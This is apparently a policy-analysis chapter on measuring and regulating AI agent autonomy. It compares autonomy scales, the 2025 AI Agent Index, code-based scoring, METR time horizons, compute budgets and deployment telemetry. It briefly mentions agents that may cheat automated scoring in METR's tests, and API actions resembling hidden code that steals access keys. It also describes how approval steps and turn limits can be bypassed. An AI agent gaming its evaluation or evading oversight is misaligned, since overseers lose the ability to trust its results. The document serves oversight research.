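Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a faulty payment page. The agent reads the files, makes a plan, edits the code, runs tests and saves its work in a version-control system, which keeps every earlier version. On the first day, the programmer has to approve each edit and command. The next day, the programmer switches on automatic approval and goes to a meeting, but the model, tools and orchestration code stay the same.

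| Scale | What it grades | Approval of each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 | 4 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 2 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks done without oversight | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Soder and colleagues, in the wording of *ASTELD* | Scope and user control | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What the owner allows | 3 | 3 or 4 |
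| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the system can do | 4 | 4 |
| Mirsky | Independence, including a sense of its own limits | 2 or 3 | The same |

These grades follow from the published definitions, but some are open to argument. On Feng's scale, a level 1 agent that suggests an action waits for the user's approval before carrying it out, which matches the first day. A grader could still argue for level 2, because the agent draws up its own plan. A hasty grader might even choose level 4 because it is named "approver", and both days would then get the same grade. That would be a mistake, because a level 4 agent asks only about obstacles and consequential steps.

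The capability grade stays at C4, where Zheng and colleagues place advanced coding agents. The permission grade might not change either. Their A3 level allows unapproved actions that a person can reverse, and their example is a coding agent that saves changes to version control. But they also assume that someone is supervising at A3. The programmer is in a meeting on the second day, so that day looks more like A4, and the case for A4 would be stronger if the agent could issue refunds to real customers.

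A law that applied to agents at level 4 or above would cover the coding agent on both days under the capability scale, only on the second day under Feng's scale, and on neither day under Mirsky's. None of the scales measures whether the programmer reads a request before approving it, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem.

### Grades for thirty real products

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied Feng's scale to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025 and sorted the products by how people use them.

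| Type of product | Number | Usual levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a person designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | | 3 to 5 |

The grades for individual products are ranges too, so a regulator who needed a single level would have to choose one. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, covers levels 2 to 4. Claude Code covers 1 to 4 because it resembles a simple chatbot in "plan mode" but takes many steps in a row by itself with automatic approval. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, gets 4 to 5 because users have little chance to step in once it starts. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for business agents, gets 1 to 3 while someone sets up an agent and 5 when a change in the company's data triggers it.

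The sample is weak evidence about AI products in general, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that could reach at least level 2. They took the wording of that requirement from "intermediate autonomy", which is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, so the same minimum standard is a 2 on one scale and a 3 on the other. A law that used the term "level 3" without naming a scale would be ambiguous even for researchers who use both.

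The Index also offers only weak evidence that different graders would agree. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. Each expert handled one category of information across all the products, which helps consistency but leaves no second set of independent grades for comparison. Other team members reviewed the entries, found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%), and settled them through discussion. But the 1,350 fields include facts like price and place of incorporation, which are much easier to agree on than a level of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues also invited the companies to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

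A proper test would have two people grade the same products separately and then correct for agreement by chance. Suppose each of them puts 24 of 30 products at level 4 or above. If they chose those products at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agreed on 27 products, or 90%, the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, would be (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69 out of a possible 1. The Index gives no such figure for autonomy. Zheng and colleagues wanted definitions clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same conclusion, but they leave measuring how much reviewers agree to future work.

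### Whether a level belongs to the model or the deployment

The coding agent's grade changed because a programmer changed a setting. Many researchers conclude that a level of autonomy describes a deployment, meaning a particular system in a particular context, and that assigning one to a model makes little sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that one model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and surroundings people give it, so they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly. Zheng and colleagues reach a similar view from practice. Their system for repairing drilling data could run at A2 or A3, and the company could switch between the two without reassessing the system's capabilities.

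This is awkward for a rule addressed to developers. Suppose a law required the developer of any level 4 system to hold a licence. Anthropic could not say whether Claude was a level 4 system, because other companies build products on Claude with their own orchestration code. It could not give a single answer for Claude Code either, because some customers approve every command and others approve none. The law would make the developer responsible for an autonomy level that these companies and customers set after release and can keep changing.

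Lawmakers could instead regulate the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The rules would then reach whoever controls the setting, but they would also cover thousands of firms, many of which cannot judge what they have bought. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem on platforms like Breeze, where the platform and its business customer build the deployed agent together, but the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

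The deployer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, but only from the levels that the product allows and the model can usefully support. The developer decides whether automatic approval exists, whether it is on by default, and which actions always need human approval. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. Soder and colleagues expect that if level 5 carried a stricter standard of care, some developers would sell level 3 or 4 agents with built-in approval for payments. An agent that usually fails after three steps is of little use at level 4, whatever the settings allow.

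### Using the highest level a product permits

If a product limits the available levels, a rule could grade it by the highest level it permits, regardless of what each customer does. That grade would be available before release, and one company would be responsible for it. Staufer and colleagues similarly judged platforms by the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) also uses product documentation to score the autonomy that each product's configuration makes available. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio score 0.816, and an AI system for medical records scores 0.488. The paper explicitly treats how much work people actually delegate as a separate matter.

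Feng and colleagues propose a formal version, the autonomy certificate, which would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. A third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit testing group, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the evidence held up. Changing the tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps by a faster route if the change was small. Coding agents gain new tools often, so renewals could become routine.

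The tests would put an agent to work with a person on standby. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it completes enough tasks to pass, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the person begins to give approvals, as a level 4 user would, and then gives more help in each later round. The agent's grade depends on the least help it needs to pass. Feng and colleagues prefer these tests to reading an agent's code, which they regard as only a preliminary check because it cannot show how agent and user interact.

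This procedure partly undoes the separation that Feng and colleagues tried to make between autonomy and capability. An agent can fail the first round because its developer built it to wait for approval, or because it isn't good enough to finish alone. Unless the graders noticed the difference in the logs, both agents could get the same grade. Giving the second agent a better model could also raise it to level 5 without any change in its design. An unreliable agent that gives its user no way to step in would fail the early rounds and get a lower grade than a reliable one, even though it is more worrying.

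Grading by the highest permitted level puts many products near the top of the scale, even if the tests work well. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code would be level 4. Comet and Breeze would both be level 5, although Breeze requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent and Comet proceeds by itself once it starts. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), places 13 of the 30 products at "frontier levels" of autonomy. A threshold at those levels would cover a large share of the market and treat cautious and reckless customers the same way.

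The exact cutoff would also be hard to defend. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so only after a user approves. If only a single click separates the two, their risks are similar, but a company's safety rules might treat the level 5 agent as much more dangerous.

"Permits" also needs a definition. Seven of the 30 products in the Index have public code for their agent framework, so a customer could remove the approval step. Even with a closed product, someone could write a short script that approves every request. If "permits" covered anything a determined user could arrange, nearly every agent would be level 5, so the rule would have to cover only the settings that the developer supplies or supports.

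A law could use both grades. The highest level of autonomy that the product's settings allow would determine the developer's duties, such as making approval the default and recording which setting each customer chooses. The level in use would determine the deployer's duties. The first grade would be enough to trigger reporting. Using it to decide whether a product may be deployed would be much harsher, because a product that failed would be unavailable even to programmers who approve every command.

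## Tests before release: reading the code and measuring capability

Before an agent is released, a regulator can read its orchestration code, which shows how much freedom the developer built in, and test how difficult a task it can finish. Researchers have developed methods for both. Until release, there are no running agents to count or customers' settings to grade.

### Scoring autonomy from the code

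In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) grade an agent by reading its orchestration code without running it. This costs less than a live test, and the agent can't do any damage during the evaluation. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Much of an AutoGen agent's autonomy depends on a few named settings, so an inspector can search the code for them.

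The inspector grades five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Actions and environment determine the agent's possible impact, and the other three determine how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | In a container, with limited access | In a container, with web access | Directly on the computer |
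| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit on turns | No limit on turns |
| Human involvement | Asks after every step | Asks only about stopping, or varies between agents | Never asks |
| Observability | Display or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

A container is a sealed-off part of a computer. An agent inside one can't directly alter the machine it runs on, although AutoGen's containers allow internet access by default.

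The school's booking system would get a middle grade for actions because its browser, email account and payment card are preset tools. If the software runs directly on the school's computer with no limit on turns, its grades for environment and orchestration would both be higher. Its grade for human involvement would be lower if the secretary has to approve every step. The grade for actions reflects their variety more than their consequences. An agent whose only tool transfers a hospital's money would get a middle grade, while one that writes and runs small programs to draw charts would get a higher one.

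Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and agreed on joint grades. Eight applications were graded higher for actions, seven for environment, seven for human involvement and three for orchestration. None was graded higher for observability, because all ten had at least some logging. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, though one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the container. A regulator might therefore influence many products by persuading the makers of a popular framework to choose cautious defaults.

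The researchers' separate grades agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders) of 0.64. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human involvement and 0.47 for observability. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools. If the separate grades for actions were split eight to two like the final ones, a kappa of 0.30 would mean any two researchers disagreed about roughly two applications in ten.

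A threshold might cover every system graded "higher" for actions, environment and human involvement. Five of the ten applications would meet it. If the rule also required unlimited turns, it would cover only Letta and Langflow, and either could avoid it by setting a limit of a million turns. Because each attribute has only three grades, a disagreement about one grade can change whether a system is covered.

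### What the code leaves out

A customer can change AutoGen's human-input setting from "always" to "never" after the inspection. Even "always" can be misleading, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if nobody answers in time. Customers control even more on platforms such as AutoGen Studio, where they build their own agents.

Code inspection can also miss human review that happens after the agent finishes its work. Suppose an agent rewrites a payment page with its input setting on "never", but the company requires an engineer to approve every change before it goes live. The agent would get the highest autonomy grade for human involvement even though a person checks all its work. The approval rule might be in a separate program or a staff handbook, not in the orchestration code.

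Teams of agents are hard to grade because a person may talk to one agent while it directs others that never consult a person. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one subagent that involves a person and others that don't. Their scoring guide puts mixed cases in the middle, but they graded Dream Team "higher" and GraphRAG "lower" for human involvement, which suggests that even they had trouble applying their method consistently.

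The code also doesn't show how capable the model is. An agent that never asks for help might finish a day's work or fail after three steps, and only a test can show which.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR obtains the figure in three steps:

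1. **Time people on each task.** Skilled professionals attempt the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR lacked usable times and relied on an expert's value instead.
2. **Run the agent.** According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens. Software scores the results, and reviewers examine runs in which the agent may have cheated the scoring.
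3. **Fit a curve.** METR estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has the form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls off with longer tasks. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

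For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two points imply that its odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles. It would therefore complete about 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that uses an agent for one particular job could therefore find it far more or less reliable than its horizon suggests.

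### Too few long tasks

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. The brackets show the margin of error (95% confidence intervals).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

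Opus 4.6's interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge it. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

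Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. If METR wanted fifty new 32-hour tasks with four human attempts at each, the attempts alone would take 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work for one person. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent reports put the doubling time at about four months.

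METR updated its tests in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although ratings had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they need human judges, which makes it harder for two testers to get the same result.

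A gate would also require a result for every model it covers. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't have the capacity to test every notable release. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon.

### The effect of the compute budget

An agent's score also depends on its test-time compute, the amount of computation it is allowed to use while working on a task. More compute lets it work longer, check its results or make several attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this effect in 2026 by varying the number of tokens allowed per task.

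AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14 hours. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. A regulator who tested with the smaller budget could therefore underestimate a model by more than a year of progress.

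Small token budgets distort the results because longer tasks need more tokens, so models run out on the longest tasks first. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets. For models from the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

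Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. The right budget therefore depends on the kind of task, so a law could not set one figure for all tasks.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown recommends replacing single scores with curves that show performance at each level of compute. Setting a threshold still requires choosing one point on the curve. Testers often choose the point where the score levels off, but METR (2026) notes in a July review of capability metrics that some scores never do. Removing the token limit can also make the tests too easy. The same review quotes AISI as saying that, without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

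Large token budgets are also expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, another 2026 conference paper, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or at most almost 27 billion tokens for one model. The paper finds that far cheaper tests can distinguish one generation of models from the next, but that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. Cheap tests may therefore be good enough to rank models but not to show reliably whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

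### How wide the error band would be

Suppose a law blocked the release of any model with a 50% horizon above ten hours. Only Opus 4.6's estimate is above that limit, but the confidence intervals of all three models in the table include it. A threshold of one hour at 80% success would have the same problem.

The upper end of Opus 4.6's 50% interval is about 11 times the lower end. Even if horizons double every four months, they take 14 months to grow that much, whereas a twofold error in training compute represents about six months.

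The law would have to specify which end of the interval counts. If the regulator had to show that a model was over the line, the lower end would count, and Opus 4.6 would pass at 5.3 hours. Developers would then benefit from imprecise tests. If the developer had to show that the model was under the line, the upper end would count, and all three models would be blocked. That would give developers a reason to pay for longer tasks and more runs, but it would also keep products off the market because nobody had built a good enough test.

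Errors in the human times can add to this uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the estimated pace of progress is little affected, but a legal threshold depends on the absolute figure. With an error of that size, a threshold set at ten hours could in effect be at about four hours or 23.

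Nguyen and Fithian question the shape of METR's curve because they found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. When they allowed for this, the estimates for some older models fell outside METR's confidence intervals. Today's leading models are well beyond that range, but nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off somewhere among tasks that take days. If it does, a threshold set there would separate models that are nearly equal in ability.

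Some evidence suggests that the measurements are repeatable. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and the results were generally within the earlier intervals. But both sets of tasks were tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's results on its own research work and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long at 80% success.

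A capability threshold would therefore need to specify the tasks, the success rate and the compute budget as well as the number of hours. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, an eight-hour limit at 80% success would permit the release of the leading models if they were tested with 2.5 million tokens but block it if they were tested with 50 million.

### Being able to act alone and being left alone

The hours in a time horizon describe how long a person would need for the task, so METR explicitly rejects reading them as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

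An agent can also run for a long time without having a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide up the problems. An agent that worked through them one after another might run for days, but this would show only that it can do one-hour tasks. How long people actually leave agents unattended has to be measured separately, with telemetry.

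A horizon, like Zheng's capability grade, stays the same whether or not a person approves each action. A regulator who judged products by horizon alone would block a very capable agent that asks permission for everything and approve a weak one that deletes files without asking.

A rule could combine the two measurements and apply only to agents that have a long horizon and code that lets them act without approval. That would exclude long-horizon agents that need approval, but also short-horizon agents that don't, which might need a rule of their own. The rule would also have to require a new assessment when the model changes. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 would more than double an agent's estimated 50% horizon, while the autonomy score of its orchestration code could stay the same.

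## Telemetry from deployed agents: what a provider can see

Telemetry can show how long people leave an agent unattended and how often they step in, because orchestration code can log every start, stop, tool call and approval. Companies that sell models and agent products already collect these records, and some began publishing findings from them in 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers but shows only one action at a time. The other source is Claude Code. Anthropic can follow whole sessions there, but people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

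### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat from mid-January.

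The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably account for part of the increase. It suggests that the decline came from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work, and from a doubling of the user base that changed the mix of sessions. New users alone could lower the 99.9th percentile, even if existing users changed nothing. If the new users doubled the number of turns but never left Claude running for 45 minutes, one turn in 2,000 would exceed that length instead of one in 1,000.

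A trigger based on turn length would also depend on how fast the model runs. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely generating text would take 18 minutes. Subagents shorten turns too. If four of them split an hour's work evenly, the turn lasts 15 minutes, although the total amount of work is the same. A law requiring review of any agent that works for more than 30 minutes without human input would miss both cases.

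### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in a four-turn session would rise from about 19% to 31%.

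Anthropic explains the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. However, the approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who keep using the product this heavily may have trusted the agent more from the start, which would explain part of the pattern.

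A regulator would conclude that experienced users supervise their agents less if it judged by approval settings, but more if it judged by interruptions.

The model also affects how much autonomy an agent has in practice. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A new model that asked fewer questions would therefore make an agent more autonomous without anyone changing a setting.

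### Claude's scores for autonomy and risk

Anthropic had Claude score each tool call in the API sample for autonomy and risk, both from 1 to 10, based on the surrounding instructions and conversation. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a high score means it operates independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

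| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine automated checks that a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Automatic meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieval of patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

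An autonomy threshold of 7 would cover the meeting reminders but not the medical records or the chemicals. Some of the actions may not be real. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone executed the trades, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Anthropic treats the scores as comparative because it never defined what a 4 or a 7 means. It relied on Claude's general judgement so that the grading could account for things nobody had foreseen. The scores are therefore evidence that agents sending meeting reminders are more autonomous than agents retrieving medical records, but not that either meets a fixed standard. A later version of Claude might also score the same action differently, so a legal threshold of 7 could cover different agents after each upgrade.

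METR (2026) provides some evidence of how well models make such judgements. A model read transcripts of agents at work and estimated how long the tasks would have taken people. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates. That may be accurate enough to follow a trend, but it is poorly suited to deciding who has crossed a threshold. Task time is also easier to check than autonomy, because someone can do the task and time it.

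Claude also classified 73% of the tool calls as having a human involved in some way and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic also cannot see any later review by a customer's staff, so the 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the requests.

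The 73% figure is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't show what share of agents had a human involved. An agent that makes 200 file edits is 100 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that issues a refund in two calls. This is partly why software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

### Why Anthropic can count actions but not agents

Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions. If a school's booking software sends 40 requests, Anthropic can count them, along with the tool calls in Claude's replies. But it can't reliably tell whether the requests came from one agent that took 40 steps or from five that took eight each.

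A provider might be able to group some of an agent's requests by matching those that begin with the same text, because each request repeats the work so far. This method would fail to link a subagent that starts with fresh instructions to its parent agent, and it could merge unrelated agents that start from the same template. Counting accounts would not help either, since one account might cover hundreds of schools.

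A provider could try to estimate the number of running agents from the number of requests it is processing, but it would have to assume what share of their running time agents spend waiting for the model. Suppose it is processing 1,000 requests at an average moment. If agents spend 40% of their running time waiting, about 2,500 of them are running. If they spend 20%, because their tools are slower, about 5,000 are running. The provider cannot see how long a customer's tools take unless it can link one request to the next, so it still has the original problem of linking requests.

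A provider could report tool calls per account today, but it could report the number of agents only for products where it runs the orchestration code. This is inconvenient for a regulator, because a few model providers would be much easier to supervise than thousands of their customers.

### Should a law require human approval?

Anthropic advises governments not to mandate particular forms of human involvement, such as approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It recommends that governments focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a stake in this advice, since such a mandate would apply to it and constant approval prompts would make its products less attractive, so the advice should be judged only on the evidence for it.

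The advice is convincing on requirements to approve every action. The firm whose agents make 12,000 tool calls a day would need each of its 40 employees to approve 300 a day, and they would probably soon stop reading the requests. The evidence that experienced users supervise well is weaker. Anthropic did not measure whether they catch more mistakes or have fewer accidents, and many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review, so supervision may develop differently in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

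A narrower rule, requiring approval only for irreversible tool calls, would avoid most of the friction. If 0.8% of the firm's calls were irreversible, there would be 96 approvals a day, or two or three for each employee. However, irreversible calls would be difficult to identify reliably. Anthropic's preferred standard is harder to enforce, because two inspectors could easily disagree about whether someone was in a position to intervene.

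### Later studies and the agents they leave out

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures autonomy partly by who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, though about 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 per prompt.

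Users whom the model rated as experts at their task got about 12 actions per prompt, while novices got five. A trigger based on actions per prompt would therefore apply most often to the people best able to supervise an agent.

Other companies' agents may not run much longer between human checks. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' survey of 306 practitioners, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before they needed human intervention.

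The method makes a large difference even for the same product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* put the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure. Its data came from a later period, with newer models and different users, but Jellyfish Research also included idle time. One agent in the data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

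Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had to make similar choices in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They counted agents as running at once only if their turns overlapped for at least 30 seconds. By that measure, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once in the week before 11 June 2026. Their measure of running time included pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as a wait for a test result, and excluded longer ones.

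They also found that 60% of turns in Codex and 22% in ChatGPT used at least one tool. A law that classified turns as agentic only if they used a tool would leave out 40% of turns in Codex, which is widely called an agent, and include 22% of turns in ChatGPT, which most people call a chatbot.

These studies tend to exclude agents that start without a person, or cannot directly identify them. Anthropic's June report leaves out Claude Code sessions that other software starts, although it says the excluded non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues exclude batch runs from their figures for running time. Jellyfish Research's data had no field that directly showed how a run began. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes a way for companies to measure their use of AI, counts only what people initiate. These measurements are therefore most likely to miss the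 agents with the least human involvement.

### Five places to collect records

A regulator could collect records from several kinds of organisation, each of which sees a different part of an agent's work.

| Source | What its records can cover | Privacy cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Tool calls and accounts across thousands of products | Low for totals, high if a person or model reads the text | Sessions, later human review, other providers' models |
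| Agent product | Sessions, subagents, approval settings and interruptions | Low for times and settings, high for text | All other products |
| Cloud host | Runs on its own agent service, and computing load on rented machines | Low for load, high if the host inspects customers' work | Agents on customers' own computers |
| Sites that agents visit | Visits and actions by agents built on any model | Low for one site, high if a regulator combines many | Agents that look like people, and work that involves no outside site |
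| Operator (the organisation that runs the agent) | Everything its orchestration code records | Low while the records stay in-house | Missing or false records |

Model providers have the broadest coverage, but grading autonomy from their data means analysing customers' text. Anthropic limits the intrusion with a tool, Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only categories and percentages. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, including METR, use the tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company, but they never saw the conversations. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals.

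Without some kind of outside access, a regulator deciding whether a company's agents exceeded an autonomy threshold would have to rely on the company's own figures. Constantin (2026) makes this point in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* about the Codex study, in which OpenAI supplied every metric. Counts are easier to audit than autonomy scores, because an inspector can check start and stop times without reading anyone's text.

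A cloud host has those times if it runs agents as a service. If it only rents out computers, it can see how heavily a machine is used but not whether the work comes from one agent, fifty agents or a weather simulation. To find out, it would have to look inside the customer's machine, which many customers would refuse to allow.

Site operators can detect agents running on any model if the agents leave recognisable traces. Anthropic cites a study of 128,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study estimated that 16–23% of the projects showed signs of coding agents by the end of October 2025. The researchers looked for configuration files and tags that name an agent as co-author, so they probably missed many cases. Requiring agents to carry identifiers would help, but each operator could still count only the visitors to its own site. If one agent visited 100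 sites, adding up their reports would count it 100 times.

An operator can keep the most complete records of its agents, but even an operator cannot tell from a list of agents which ones are active. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026) describes one researcher's system, which had folders for 18 agent roles and produced 234,302 distinct log records for its main agent. The folders did not show which roles had run on a given date.

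Operators' records matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a company runs such a model on its own computers with its own orchestration code, no model provider, product maker or cloud host receives telemetry. The owners of outside tools may notice the agent's requests, but an agent that uses only the company's internal files leaves no trace outside the company. A trigger based on providers' telemetry would miss all of these agents.

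### OpenTelemetry

Combining records from different organisations requires a common format. The leading candidate in these sources is OpenTelemetry, an open standard that programmers already use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and labels. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and using a tool. The standard also distinguishes calls to agents on a remote service from calls to agents that run locally (Greptime, 2026).

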